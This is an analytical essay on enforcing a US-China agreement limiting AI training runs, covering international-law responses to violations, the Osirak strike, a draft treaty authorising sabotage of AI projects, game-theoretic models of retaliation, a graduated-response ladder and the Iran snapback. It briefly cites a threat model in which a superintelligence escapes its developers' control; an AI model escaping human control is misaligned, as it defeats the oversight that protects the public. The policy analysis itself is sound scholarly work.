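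A government can sometimes use a secret tip to get evidence it can show others. If a spy reports hidden chips in a warehouse, his government can use one of its routine annual visits to inspect the building and photograph what is there. To avoid exposing him, it could also inspect four other buildings that look equally suspicious in satellite images. This uses four extra visits, but the spy can stay in place and the government can give the photographs to the council.

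## Which responses to a violation are lawful

Even if Washington correctly concludes from strong evidence that China has broken the reference agreement, not every response is lawful. A response is lawful if international law permits it, legitimate if other governments and the public accept it as justified, and effective if it stops the violation or discourages the next one.

A response can meet one of these standards and fail another. After NATO bombed Yugoslavia in 1999 without the UN Security Council's approval, an independent commission judged the campaign illegal but legitimate. A ban on selling chips to a violator could be lawful but achieve nothing if the violator already has the chips it needs.

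### Unfriendly acts and suspended treaties

The mildest response is retorsion. In a draft commentary on state responsibility, the International Law Commission (2001), a UN body of legal experts, defines it as "unfriendly" conduct that breaks no obligation of the state engaging in it. Examples include limits on diplomatic contacts, embargoes and an end to voluntary aid. The United States could refuse visas to Chinese AI researchers or stop selling China advanced chips, as long as no treaty entitles China to either. Because these acts are lawful anyway, the United States needs no proof of a violation and could take them after a single doubtful alarm.

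Under Article 60 of the 1969 *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties*, a country can also suspend or terminate a two-country treaty if the other country commits a material breach. A breach is material if a party repudiates the treaty without a right to do so, or violates a provision essential to the treaty's object or purpose. This test depends on how important the provision is, whereas a violation is significant only if it changes the parties' relative security. Refusing one inspection might therefore be a material breach even if the building was empty.

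Article 65 requires the complaining government to notify the other government of what it intends to do and why. It must then wait at least three months for objections, "except in cases of special urgency". If the other government objects, the two must seek a peaceful settlement. In three months, 10,000 H100s could complete three training runs of 10²⁵ FLOP each, so the complaining government would almost certainly plead urgency.

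The United States never ratified the Vienna Convention, although it accepts much of it as binding custom, so lawyers could argue about whether the convention's three-month notice period applies. The parties can avoid this argument by writing their own timetable, because Article 60 lets a treaty set its own rules for breaches. In February 2019, the United States relied on both general law and the treaty's own terms when it suspended its obligations under the INF Treaty because of Russia's 9M729 missile and gave the six months' notice that the treaty required for withdrawal.

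Suspension is awkward for an agreement that depends on inspections because it releases both sides. If Washington suspends the rules on access, Beijing no longer has to admit inspectors either. Under Article 45, a government may also lose the right to invoke a breach if it knows about the breach but behaves as if it accepts the treaty's continuation. An intelligence agency that withholds its evidence for two years to protect a spy could therefore weaken its own government's legal position.

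### Countermeasures and their conditions

A countermeasure is a non-forcible act that would normally be unlawful but that the law allows when its purpose is to make a wrongdoing state comply. For example, if China stops sending the secretariat its chip records, the United States may withhold its own. China must still deliver its records, but it would not have to if the United States had suspended that part of the agreement.

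The rules are in Articles 22 and 49 to 54 of the International Law Commission's *Responsibility of States for Internationally Wrongful Acts* (2001). These articles aren't a treaty. As Tams (2002) records, the UN General Assembly took note of them and commended them to governments. Courts often rely on them all the same. They set the following conditions:

1. The target must actually have committed a wrong. A government that misjudges this acts at its own risk and may become the wrongdoer.
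2. The aim must be to make the target stop and repair the harm, not to punish it.
3. The injured government must first call on the target to comply, announce its decision and offer to negotiate. It may take urgent steps, such as temporarily freezing assets, before the announcement.
4. The countermeasure must be commensurate with the injury, taking into account the gravity of the wrong and the rights involved.
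5. Its effects must be reversible as far as possible, and it must end once the target has complied.
6. It may not involve the threat or use of force, and it may not violate fundamental human rights or the protection of diplomats and their archives. The injured government must also keep following any dispute procedure that applies.

The International Law Commission illustrates proportionality with two cases, one of which is a 1970s aviation dispute. France refused to let Pan Am switch aircraft in London on flights from the American west coast, and the United States responded by ordering the suspension of Air France's flights to Los Angeles. The arbitrators accepted this response, even though its economic effect was somewhat more severe than that of France's refusal, because the dispute raised a question of principle for many other air agreements.

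The International Court of Justice reached the opposite result in a 1997 case about the Danube. Hungary had wrongly abandoned a joint dam project, and Czechoslovakia had responded by diverting the river. The court found the diversion disproportionate because it deprived Hungary of its fair share of the water.

By these standards, withholding records from a rival that has withheld its own is fairly safe. A remote command that pauses the rival's chips for a week might also be lawful if it damages nothing. A command that burns out the chips would do irreversible damage and would probably be a use of force.

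Treaty parties can also restrict countermeasures. Members of the World Trade Organization, for example, must get permission before retaliating for a breach of its rules. An AI agreement could sensibly bar parties from suspending inspections as a countermeasure, so that a dispute over records doesn't leave both sides unable to check compliance.

### When the UN Charter allows force

The UN Charter forbids states to threaten or use force against each other, with two exceptions. One is force authorised by the Security Council. Under Chapter VII, the Council can identify a threat to peace and then impose sanctions or authorise force. These decisions need at least nine of its 15 votes and no veto from the United States, China, Russia, Britain or France.

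Article 51 of the UN Charter preserves the right of self-defence "if an armed attack occurs", until the Security Council has taken the necessary measures. Governments disagree about whether a state may strike first when an attack is imminent. Far fewer accept force against a danger that might arise later.

### Four violations

The table applies these rules to four violations of the reference agreement, with each country as the violator in two of them.

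| Violation | Lawful responses | Unlawful responses |
|---|---|---|
| The United States reports a permitted run three days late | Protest; retorsion; withholding Chinese records until the report arrives | Any use of force; lasting penalties |
| China turns inspectors away | Retorsion; refusing Chinese inspection requests in kind; suspending the agreement | Forcing entry; searching Chinese embassy files |
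| An American company trains a model in secret | A demand that Washington stop it; retorsion; countermeasures if Washington is responsible | Countermeasures if Washington broke no duty; any use of force |
| A secret Chinese state project is near completion | Retorsion; urgent countermeasures; suspending or ending the agreement; Security Council measures | Forcible countermeasures, such as destroying equipment |

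China could call the late declaration a material breach, because prompt declaration is the whole purpose of the reference agreement. American lawyers would reply that the declaration did arrive. After that, China can demand little more than an apology. The International Law Commission considers it highly unlikely that countermeasures would be justified against a state that has stopped its wrongful act and offered compensation but has not apologized. Listing minor breaches in the agreement would prevent most of this argument.

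When China turns inspectors away, the dispute is over whether managed access entitled it to do so. If a tribunal later found that China was entitled to refuse, the American retaliation would be the only breach. Washington might instead hack into the data center to get the information. The law on such spying is unsettled, as explained earlier, but a secret intrusion is a poor countermeasure either way because it gives China no notice and no reason to let the inspectors back in.

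A government that promised to prevent secret runs is in breach if one occurs, even if a company acted alone. But if Washington promised only to take reasonable care, it might not be in breach if a company fooled diligent officials. Under Article 11 of the International Law Commission's text, Washington would also become responsible if it acknowledged the run and adopted it as its own, perhaps by taking over the model for its armed forces.

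It is harder to say how Washington could repair the harm. The preferred legal remedy is to restore the earlier situation, which would mean deleting the weights, but nobody could prove that every copy was gone. China might therefore keep its countermeasures in place indefinitely, and Washington would call them punishment.

The serious dispute over the Chinese state project is whether using force against it would be lawful. The United States could claim self-defence, or it could plead necessity, which doesn't require the target to have done anything wrong. Under Article 25, necessity excuses an unlawful act if it is the only way to protect an essential interest from "a grave and imminent peril" and doesn't seriously impair another state's essential interest. Necessity might excuse a cyber operation that interrupts a training run without damaging anything.

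Necessity can't excuse the violation of a peremptory norm, a rule that states may not set aside even by treaty. Lawyers generally agree that the ban on aggression is such a rule, so a government can't use the plea to justify bombing a data center. A government that contributed to the danger, for instance by running a similar project, can't plead necessity at all.

### The argument for bombing a data center

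An argument that self-defence permits an attack on the project needs five premises:

1. The finished system would be used for an armed attack, or would do as much harm as one.
2. The evidence that the project exists and will succeed is sufficiently certain.
3. The danger is imminent.
4. Nothing short of force would prevent it.
5. The force is proportionate to the danger.

Training a model isn't an armed attack, so the first premise depends on what happens afterwards. If Beijing plans to disable American defences as soon as the model works, the comparison with an attack is reasonable. But Scher and colleagues worry mainly about a system that escapes its developers' control. That would be an accident that also threatens China, and Article 51 was written for attacks. A plea of necessity would fit better, but necessity doesn't excuse force.

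The second premise combines several uncertain judgements. Suppose American officials are 90 per cent sure that the project exists, think it has a 50 per cent chance of producing superintelligence, and put the chance that a superintelligence would cause a catastrophe at 20 per cent. The overall probability of a catastrophe is then 9 per cent. Given the stakes, someone who weighs costs and benefits might consider that ample reason to act, but courts ask for proof of an attack. In 2003 the International Court of Justice put the burden on the United States to show that Iran had attacked its ships, and found the evidence insufficient.

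Imminence can mean that an attack is about to happen or that the last chance to prevent it is about to pass. The traditional standard, from an 1837 dispute over the steamship *Caroline*, is stricter and requires an instant and overwhelming need for self-defence. A training run with three days left doesn't meet it, since the finished model might not do anything hostile for months. Supporters of a strike would use the last-chance meaning and point out that once the weights exist, someone can copy them to places a strike can't reach. Most weapons can't be copied this way. But the last-chance meaning would also let a government strike long before it knew whether anyone planned an attack.

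The possibility of copying also weakens the fourth premise. If the laboratory saves its weights every 42 minutes and keeps a copy elsewhere, bombing the building destroys less than an hour of training. The project would still have to find another 10,000 chips, which could take months, or a few days if it can reassign chips that now serve customers. A strike that can't end the danger is hard to call necessary, especially if Washington hasn't yet tried an ultimatum or urgent countermeasures.

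Proportionality should limit the harm that a use of force does to technicians, nearby residents, and the hospitals and businesses that use the same data center. But if the danger is human extinction, almost any amount of force looks proportionate, so the limit restrains very little. The argument then depends on its weakest part, the evidence for the first two premises.

### The strike on Osirak

Israel made a similar argument in 1981. On 7 June its aircraft bombed Osirak, a French-built reactor near Baghdad that Iraq had not yet loaded with fuel. Israel said it had acted in self-defence because the reactor would produce material for bombs. It also said this was the last chance to destroy the reactor safely, because bombing it after it started up would have spread radioactive fallout.

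In Resolution 487, the Security Council rejected the argument. All 15 members, including the United States, voted in favour of the resolution (UN Security Council, 1981). According to Palquest, an online encyclopedia about Palestine, it "strongly" condemned the attack and called on Israel to refrain from any more such attacks or threats. It also recognised Iraq's right to a peaceful nuclear programme, considered Iraq entitled to redress, and called on Israel to open its own nuclear facilities to international safeguards (UN Security Council, 1981).

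Israel's raid on the Osirak reactor failed to meet several of the five premises. Iraq was years away from a bomb, and inspectors had not reported a violation at the reactor. The American ambassador, Jeane Kirkpatrick, said her government's judgement against the raid was based on Israel's failure to exhaust peaceful means. The raid was condemned even though it was limited to one site. The case therefore counts heavily against treating a last chance to act as an imminent attack.

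The Security Council resolution condemning Israel's strike on Iraq's Osirak reactor is weaker evidence about a proven AI violation. A secret AI project near completion would already have broken an agreement, whereas Iraq had accepted inspection of Osirak. The resolution also doesn't define imminence, and the Council is a political body whose votes depend partly on who is involved. It passed no comparable condemnation after Israel and the United States bombed Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025, when the United States could have vetoed one.

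In the resolution, the Council also called the attack a serious threat to the entire safeguards system, a concern that applies directly to AI. Governments accept inspectors partly because they expect declared sites to be safer than secret ones. If a rival bombs a declared data center, other governments have a good reason not to declare theirs. Iraq went on to seek a bomb at secret sites, which inspectors discovered only after the 1991 Gulf War. Historians still disagree about whether the raid slowed Iraq down or made it more determined.

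### What Article XII would authorise

Article XII of the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues would authorise "Protective Actions" on credible evidence that a state or anyone else is violating the treaty to develop superintelligence, or imminently intends to. The actions include sabotage by hacking, seizing chip clusters, and military attacks on AI hardware. Any party could act without asking the Executive Council first.

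The draft goes well beyond the usual versions of self-defence. The forbidden activity has to be under way or imminent, but the harm it might cause can be years off. The forbidden activities also include research into better training methods. Read literally, the draft would let a party attack a laboratory that had only one server if credible evidence showed that the laboratory's research was aimed at superintelligence, although the draft also requires every action to be necessary and proportionate.

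Scher and colleagues include several safeguards against misuse. Force is a last resort, and except in emergencies a government must first try other approaches, such as sanctions, visa bans or an appeal to the Security Council. It may not use a Protective Action as a pretext for conquest, regime change or taking resources. It must publish the action's purpose, targets and stopping conditions, though it may delay doing so for security reasons. The action ends when the coalition certifies that the forbidden activity has stopped. The Executive Council then reviews the action and can call for sanctions if it was unjustified.

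These rules would make a dishonest justification easier to expose, but they leave the main decisions to the attacker. The attacker decides whether there is an emergency and whether its evidence is credible. It has to limit harm to civilians, but only "wherever practical, subject to mission requirements". If the council needs consensus for its review, as it does for challenge inspections, the United States or China could block a finding against itself. The parties promise not to retaliate against a Protective Action that meets the requirements, but a government under attack would probably insist that the attack did not meet them.

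Scher and colleagues argue that states will act against such a threat whatever a treaty says, and that an explicit clause makes deterrence clearer and allows rules against abuse. That is a reasonable argument for regulating force, but it doesn't show that the force is lawful. Neither do most of their precedents, which are the UN sanctions on Iran, the Stuxnet cyberattack on Iranian centrifuges, the 2025 strikes and the 1998 bombing of Iraq. The Security Council authorized the sanctions, but the other cases mainly show what governments have been willing to do. The list of precedents for the article omits the attack on Osirak, which the Council condemned.

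The best argument that a treaty could make such an attack on one of its parties lawful is that the party consented. Under Article 20 of the International Law Commission's text, valid consent makes an act lawful towards the state that gave it, within the limits of that consent. This is why a government may invite foreign troops onto its territory. China would have consented by joining the treaty, and supporters could argue that a party can't cancel its consent just because the clause is about to be used against it.

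Opponents could answer that the Charter forbids an attack to which the government currently objects, and that the Charter prevails over other treaties. Article 53 of the *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* also voids a treaty that conflicts with a peremptory norm. Lawyers have not settled the matter.

A 1960 treaty shows how such a clause can fail. In it, Britain, Greece and Turkey reserved the right to take action in Cyprus with the "sole aim" of restoring its constitutional order. Turkey relied on this right when it invaded in 1974, and its troops are still there. The draft's ban on permanent occupation would forbid this, but the words "sole aim" arguably forbade it too and did not prevent it.

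The argument from consent does not apply to a country that never joined the treaty, because under Article 34 of the Vienna Convention, a treaty creates no obligations for an outsider without its consent. If the United States and China agreed that either could bomb a secret AI project in a third country, they would gain no new right against that country. They would still need a valid claim of self-defence or the Security Council's authority.

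### Vetoes and countries that never signed

The United States and China could each veto any Security Council resolution authorising sanctions or force in response to its own violation. A party to a dispute must abstain when the Council votes on recommendations for a peaceful settlement, but not when it votes on sanctions or force.

The Charter does not allow states to use force on their own because the Council is blocked, although some people conclude that it does. The lack of such an exception protects both the United States and China, since it would entitle China, for example, to bomb data centers in Texas after an American veto. Lawful enforcement between them therefore depends on retorsion, countermeasures and the right to end the agreement. American and Soviet arms control treaties depended on much the same tools, even though these may seem weak against a decisive violation.

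A country that never signed an agreement does not break it by training a large model, so its rivals have no wrongful act to answer with countermeasures. They can still use retorsion, and the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues would bar its parties from selling AI chips to countries outside it. That ban would give other countries a strong reason to join, but it would have little effect on a country that already has enough chips or can make its own.

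If the United States and China wanted the same rule for everyone, the Security Council would become much more useful, because its decisions under Chapter VII bind all UN members. In 2004 it required every state to act to keep weapons of mass destruction away from terrorists and other non-state groups, including states that had never signed the relevant treaties. A similar resolution could limit training runs everywhere, unless Russia, Britain or France vetoed it. India or Brazil might then object that the two leading AI powers had imposed limits on countries that had no say in them. The resolution would still bind them, but inspectors would need their help to find hidden data centers, and resentful governments might give very little.

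## Responding in steps

A government can have several lawful responses to a violation and still be unwilling to use any of them. The American strategist Fred Iklé described this problem in "After Detection—What?", a *Foreign Affairs* article published in January 1961, during the negotiations on a nuclear test ban. He pointed out that a country has little reason to fear detection if it expects to discourage the other side's response, get around it, or live with it.

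Iklé had examined the possible responses a year earlier in a RAND memorandum, *The Violation of Arms-Control Agreements* (Iklé, 1960). World opinion might turn against the violator, and the injured country might take political action. It might also rebuild the military position it would have had without an agreement, or go further. Iklé expected little from the milder responses, as Roberts (2001) recounts in *Revisiting Fred Iklé's 1961 Question, "After Detection—What?"* He thought the public would soon forget a violation and that sanctions would deter cautious governments more than adventurous ones. He also thought the injured country might give up sanctions to protect a policy it cared about more.

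Restoring the old military position is also a weak deterrent. Suppose China trains a secret model, and the United States responds only by leaving the agreement and training a model of its own. China then loses only what the agreement was worth to it. If that was nothing, L is zero in the condition p ≥ G/(G + L), and only certain detection would deter cheating. Iklé summed up the cheater's attitude as "heads you lose, tails we're even". He therefore wanted the injured country to be ready to spend more on defence and risk a faster arms race. Two governments that signed an AI agreement because they feared a race would find that threat awkward to make.

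A graduated response is a series of steps whose severity rises with the gravity, certainty and persistence of a violation. It gives governments an option short of racing. Automatic punishment would impose the same penalty for a late report as for a secret military project. In case-by-case bargaining, governments choose a response only after the violation, when the violator can offer favours to some of them and threaten others. With a graduated response, they agree on the steps and deadlines beforehand, but somebody still has to judge which step the facts justify.

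### Why the future has to matter

Game theorists study threats like these with the repeated prisoner's dilemma. In each round, two countries choose whether to comply or cheat. In the usual example, each gets R = 3 points if both comply and P = 1 if both cheat. If only one cheats, it gets T = 5 and the other gets S = 0. In a single round, a country gets more by cheating, whatever the other does.

If the game continues, each country can threaten to stop complying for good once the other cheats. Let δ be the weight a government gives to the next round compared with the present one. It is lower if the government is impatient or doubts that the relationship will last. Complying forever is worth R/(1 − δ). Cheating is worth T once and P in every later round, which comes to T + δP/(1 − δ). Complying is at least as good when

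δ ≥ (T − R)/(T − P).

With the payoffs above, δ has to be at least 0.5. If being the only one to cheat were worth 100 instead of 5, δ would have to be at least 0.98. If cheating gave one country lasting dominance, cooperation would be even harder to sustain, because there might be no later rounds in which to punish that country.

Slow responses also make cheating more attractive. If the cheater gets T for n rounds before the other side reacts, δⁿ must be at least (T − R)/(T − P) for cooperation to hold. In the usual example, a three-round delay raises the required δ from 0.5 to 0.79, and a ten-round delay to 0.93.

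A known end date causes a different problem, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* explains. In the last round nobody can punish cheating, so both players cheat. Cooperating in the round before therefore can't secure cooperation later, so they cheat then too, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round. Real people mostly cooperate until the last few rounds. Still, a government that knows when an AI agreement will expire has less reason to comply as the date approaches, so negotiators would be wise to settle well in advance what will replace it.

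The formula shows only that compliance can last, since permanent cheating on both sides is also stable. *On the Determinants of Cooperation in Infinitely Repeated Games* (Dal Bó and Fréchette, 2016) surveys experiments containing more than 150,000 choices and finds that people cooperate more often when the payoffs make lasting cooperation possible, but this doesn't mean that most people will. Players in such experiments also see exactly what the other player did, while data center inspectors don't have such exact knowledge of what a rival did.

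### When one side misreads the other

In the early 1980s the political scientist Robert Axelrod held tournaments between computer programs that played this game. The winner was tit-for-tat, which cooperates in the first round and then copies the other player's last move.

Tit-for-tat does badly when players make mistakes. If two countries use it and each cheats by accident, or appears to, 1 per cent of the time, a mistake happens about once every 50 rounds. The other country retaliates in the next round, the first country retaliates for that, and they take turns cheating until another mistake happens. That mistake may restore cooperation or leave both countries cheating at once. Over a long game, the four combinations of moves become equally common, so each country cooperates only half the time and its average payoff falls from 3 to 2.25.

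Some forgiveness repairs this. Let g be the probability of overlooking a defection. If g is too high, the other country can profit by cheating now and then. Cheating once gains it T − R, which is 2. In the next round it gets S instead of R with probability 1 − g, so it expects to lose 3(1 − g). This loss cancels the gain only if g is at most one third. A country that always cheats gets T when it is forgiven and P otherwise, which averages 1 + 4g. This is no better than R, which is 3, if g is at most one half. The lower limit applies, so a country should forgive about one defection in three. (The encyclopedia entry gives 25 per cent, but its own formula also works out to a third.) After a mistake, the two countries then retaliate twice on average before one forgives.

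In *Cooperation in alternating interactions with memory constraints*, where players take turns, stable cooperation is possible only if the error rate is below ½(1 − c/b). Here c is what a player gives up by cooperating and b is what the other player gains. If b is three times c, errors must occur in fewer than a third of moves. Forgiveness can't sustain an agreement whose monitors are wrong more often than this limit allows.

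The side that made the mistake can also help restore cooperation. Wu and Axelrod (1995), in *How to Cope with Noise in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*, found that a generous tit-for-tat works very well against players who have not adapted to errors. If the others have adapted, a contrite version restores cooperation faster, because a player who cheated by accident accepts the retaliation without hitting back. An AI company whose software failed to record a training run could show contrition by admitting the failure and accepting extra inspections. After a false alarm, however, an honest government has nothing to apologise for, so only the accuser can prevent retaliation, by checking its evidence and being willing to let some suspicions go.

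Computer tournaments offer some support for responding in steps. A program called Gradual Tit for Tat retaliates for longer each time the other player cheats, then cooperates for two rounds to offer peace. It won tournaments against programs that its designers had picked as good opponents. In another tournament, 10 per cent of moves went wrong at random, and tit-for-tat finished sixth of 21. A version that retaliated only after two defections in a row did better. These rankings depend heavily on which other programs take part, so a government can't use them to decide how many steps its response should have.

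### Fines in cash and sake

In *Governing the Commons* (1990), Elinor Ostrom studied how people shared pastures, forests, fisheries and irrigation canals. She compared arrangements that had lasted, some for centuries, with others that had failed. Graduated sanctions were one of eight features she found in the lasting ones. In one Japanese village, a patrolman who caught someone breaking the rules of the common land could settle a minor case by demanding cash and sake. Serious offenders risked ostracism and eventually banishment.

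Ostrom thought that a small fine could work because most people will follow a rule as long as they believe others do. When an offender is fined, they learn that somebody noticed, and their neighbours feel reassured that they aren't being taken advantage of. In 2010 Michael Cox, Gwen Arnold and Sergio Villamayor Tomás reviewed 91 studies of shared resources and found her eight principles well supported.

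A village has advantages that two rival governments lack. A villager who cuts too much grass does little harm, so the others can start with a mild penalty. Dozens of neighbours share the trouble of punishing him, and most of them don't want his land. If the United States punishes China, it bears most of the burden itself, and China may suspect that the real purpose is to hold back a competitor. Nobody can banish either country. Ostrom's evidence therefore supports mild first steps for small or doubtful violations, but it has very little bearing on a violation that could decide which country dominates the other.

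### A ladder for the reference agreement

The appendix to *Verifying International Agreements on AI* lists five escalating ways to act on unclear evidence. Sanctions and suspension can be added as more severe steps. The paper doesn't specify when each option should apply or who should decide. The table specifies both for the reference agreement between the United States and China, assuming that a joint secretariat receives chip records daily. The probabilities and deadlines are illustrative.

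| Step | Trigger | Evidence of a violation | Time limit | Who decides | How it ends |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Clarification | A gap in the records | The gap itself | 2 days to answer | The secretariat or either government | The secretariat accepts the answer |
| 2. Focused investigation | No adequate answer | 10 per cent probability | 5 days | The secretariat | Extra checks explain the gap |
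| 3. More intrusive check of one cluster | A specific doubt remains | 30 per cent | 3 days | The secretariat, unless both governments object | Inspectors leave and the host keeps all secret data |
| 4. Pause of that cluster | The doubt remains, or a run could finish first | 50 per cent, or 30 if a run could finish | 7 days, renewable once | The secretariat, unless both governments object | Chips restart; the accuser pays if it was wrong |
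| 5. Partial penalty, such as delayed chip deliveries | Refusal of step 3 or 4, or repeated unexplained gaps | 80 per cent | 30 days | The injured government, from an agreed list | It lapses unless the government renews it |
| 6. Wider sanctions | An undeclared run above the threshold | 90 per cent | Review every 90 days | The injured government and any partners | The run stops and inspectors get its records |
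| 7. Suspension of the agreement | A significant violation that continues | 90 per cent, with a published summary | 14 days' notice | The injured government | New declarations and a full inspection |

Suppose a Chinese cluster of 10,000 H100s sends no usable records for three days. Its chips could have performed about 10²⁴ FLOP in that time. The secretariat asks for an explanation on day 3 and gets a poor one on day 5. It investigates until day 10 and checks the cluster more closely until day 13. If doubts remain, the operator has to switch the chips off. A secret run of 10²⁵ FLOP would take the cluster 29 days, so it would be less than half finished by then. A power meter can easily confirm that the chips are off.

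An honest operator might have to go through any of the first four steps, so none of them should count as punishment or require an admission of guilt. A government could also agree to go no higher than step 2 when an operator reports its own mistake within a day, which would give companies a reason to admit mistakes promptly. From step 5 upwards, the response has to meet the legal conditions for penalties as well as the ladder's own rules. A partial penalty for an unproven violation could include only acts that are lawful anyway or that the treaty expressly permits.

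The column for who decides is the hardest to negotiate. If steps 3 and 4 needed both governments' consent, the suspect could block them, so in the table they go ahead unless both governments object. That gives the secretariat a great deal of power, and a staff with equal numbers of Americans and Chinese might split evenly on every serious case. The two countries would probably need a director from a third country to break ties, and would have to trust that person with the power to switch off their data centers for up to two weeks.

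### Small violations

A violator could keep the response on the lower steps by keeping each violation small. Suppose an operator hides 500,000 chip-hours each month and always has an excuse. No single month looks serious, but in 14 months the hidden work adds up to seven million chip-hours, enough for a training run of 10²⁵ FLOP.

The secretariat can deal with this by keeping a running total. Hidden work adds up to six million hours over a year, while honest errors partly cancel out because some are too high and others too low. If honest errors are independent and typically 500,000 hours a month, they typically total about 1.7 million over a year. A rule that moved any site with more than four million unexplained hours in a year to step 3 would catch this operator and wrongly flag about 1 per cent of honest sites. The secretariat would also need national totals, because a government could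 spread the hidden work over many buildings. Governments can still waive the penalty for an individual error, as long as the error stays on record.

### Runs that finish first

A response process that takes two weeks is too slow for a cluster of 100,000 H100s, which could finish the same run on the day the secretariat asked its first question. For such clusters, a loss of records has to trigger an immediate pause, and the steps that would normally come first can follow while the chips are off. At $2 an hour per chip, a five-day pause would cost $24 million, which the accuser could pay if the operator turned out to be innocent.

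If inspectors find a hidden cluster only after the model is finished, the remaining steps can only punish or restore the balance.

*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) proposes relying more on enforcement that works before a violation. It compares this to withholding tax from wages, and seizing chips after a violation to collecting back taxes. Chips that run large jobs only with a licence would stop a forbidden run without any ladder of responses, but rivals have good reason to distrust them. The ladder works best for violations that take weeks at known sites, and for everyday disputes that might otherwise wreck the agreement.

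### Penalties that hurt the punisher

An American ban on chip sales to China would cost American chip companies money, and China would probably retaliate. Once a violation has happened, forgiving it may hurt the United States less than carrying out the threat, and a rival that can work this out has reason to doubt the threat. Tit-for-tat has the same weakness. If one player cheats once and the other retaliates, they alternate between payoffs of 5 and 0, which average 2.5 per round. If the injured player forgave the cheating, both would go back to getting 3 per round.

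Other countries may not share the burden of responding either. Roberts noted that Middle Eastern governments took little interest in North Korea's violations of the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, and East Asian governments took little interest in Iraq's. A secret Chinese training run might likewise alarm Japan but hardly concern Brazil.

The violator may also care more about the outcome than anyone trying to stop it. The National Institute for Public Policy (2021), an American research organisation, looked for unequal stakes, among other things, in past violations. Its study, *Securing Compliance With Arms Control Agreements*, covers the Treaty of Versailles, the Krasnoyarsk radar, Iraq and North Korea. After Versailles, Germany wanted to rearm far more than Britain wanted to fight to prevent it, and in 1936 German troops marched into the demilitarised Rhineland unopposed.

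Governments can reduce the problem by choosing penalties that do them little harm. The United States did this over the Krasnoyarsk radar when it refused to conclude a new arms treaty, which the Soviet Union also wanted, until the radar was gone. A threat can also work before anyone has to carry it out. According to Roberts, the American negotiator Robert Gallucci credited sanctions with helping to move North Korea's leaders in the nuclear crisis of the 1990s.

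Penalties that are easy to impose make the lower steps believable, but not the higher ones. A violator may accept a delay in chip deliveries and bet that wider sanctions will never come. The injured government could announce its response publicly in advance to make backing down more embarrassing, but that would also make it harder to back down after a false alarm.

### Iran and the snapback

The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran included a pre-agreed response to violations, which diplomats called snapback. Iran accepted limits on enriching uranium, and in return the Security Council provided for lifting its sanctions in Resolution 2231. Western governments expected Russia or China to veto any attempt to bring the sanctions back, so the negotiators let any country still in the deal trigger their return by notifying the Council of "significant non-performance". The sanctions would then return after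 30 days unless the Council voted to keep them lifted, and any permanent member could veto that vote.

The United States was the first country to abandon the deal. It withdrew in May 2018 and restored its own sanctions, although the IAEA had reported that Iran was keeping to the limits. Iran began to exceed them in 2019 and raised its uranium enrichment in stages, from 3.67 per cent to 20 per cent in January 2021 and 60 per cent that April. When the Trump administration tried to trigger snapback in August 2020, 13 of the Council's 15 members objected, mostly because the United States had left the deal.

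Britain, France and Germany could have used snapback years before they did. They opened the deal's dispute procedure in January 2020 but did not take the case to the Council, because they still hoped to save the agreement. The procedure's only penalty was the return of all the sanctions, which looked excessive as a response to any one of Iran's small steps. By the time they acted, Iran had more than 400 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 per cent, which needs little further enrichment to reach weapons grade.

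They notified the Council on 28 August 2025, seven weeks before the right to do so expired. Israel and the United States had bombed Iranian nuclear sites in June, and Iran had suspended cooperation with inspectors. The three governments offered to delay snapback by up to six months if Iran let the inspectors back in, accounted for its uranium and resumed talks with Washington. The threat had some effect, because on 9 September Iran and the IAEA agreed on a procedure for resuming inspections. The Europeans did not think this was enough. A resolution to keep the sanctions lifted and a Russian and Chinese proposal for a delay each won only four votes, and the sanctions returned at the end of September.

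The procedure worked as intended, because neither Russia nor China could block it. The European Union also restored its own sanctions. But Russia and China declared the return of the UN sanctions legally void, which gave them a reason not to enforce those sanctions. American sanctions had already hurt Iran's oil trade and banks for seven years, so the restored sanctions added less than they would have in 2018. Iran abandoned its September arrangement with the IAEA, and in November the agency still could not verify where the highly enriched uranium was. The June bombing makes it hard to tell how much of this was due to snapback, but the sanctions did not bring Iran back into compliance in the months that followed.

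An AI agreement could borrow the reversed vote, which would be especially useful between two countries that both have a veto. It would also need restrictions that could snap back. The United States might relax its export controls on AI chips when the agreement began, and China its controls on rare earths, with each set of controls returning automatically unless both governments agreed otherwise. Chips already delivered would stay where they were, just as Iran kept its uranium. The timetable would have to be much shorter than the Iran deal's, which allowed 35 days for the dispute procedure and then 30 days in the Council. In those 65 days, 10,000 H100s could finish two training runs of 10²⁵ FLOP.

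Negotiators would also have to plan how to lift the penalty. After September 2025, the Europeans could not quickly offer Iran an end to the UN sanctions in return for inspections, because lifting them would require a new resolution that any permanent member of the Security Council could veto.

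## Threatening to sabotage a rival's AI project

The sanctions on Iran returned because Iran had accepted limits and then exceeded them. A government can also threaten to stop a rival's AI project when the rival has promised nothing. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, argue that the United States and China are already in such a standoff, which they call Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM). Each country can expect the other to sabotage any project that seems about to give it dominance through AI, so neither has much reason to attempt one. (Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, a research non-profit, Eric Schmidt used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang then ran the data company Scale AI.)

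Written out in steps, the argument runs as follows:

1. A rival that alone controls a superintelligence, or that builds one and loses control of it, threatens other countries' survival.
2. Other countries can see such a project in time.
3. They can disable it, or at least set it back far enough to matter.
4. They would do so despite the risk of retaliation, and the rival believes this.
5. Both sides know all of this, and each knows that the other knows it.

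Hendrycks and colleagues mainly want to deter an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems develop better AI systems with no human help. They imagine 10,000 copies of an AI researcher that each work 100 times as fast as a person. In theory, the copies could do the work of a million people, but even if they made progress only ten times faster, a decade of AI development would fit into a year.

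### How MAIM differs from nuclear deterrence

Nuclear deterrence rests on retaliation. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) describes it with a short formula. A government considering a first strike would win a prize V if the strike disarmed its enemy, which happens with probability π. If the strike failed, the government would suffer destruction D, and striking costs I either way. A first strike breaks even when

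V = [I + (1 − π) × D] / π.

Let I be 1 and D be 100. If the strike has a 90 per cent chance of disarming the enemy, it is worthwhile for any prize worth more than about 12. At 10 per cent, the prize would have to be worth more than 910. If the enemy has submarines that are almost certain to survive a first strike, π is close to zero and no realistic prize is large enough to justify the strike.

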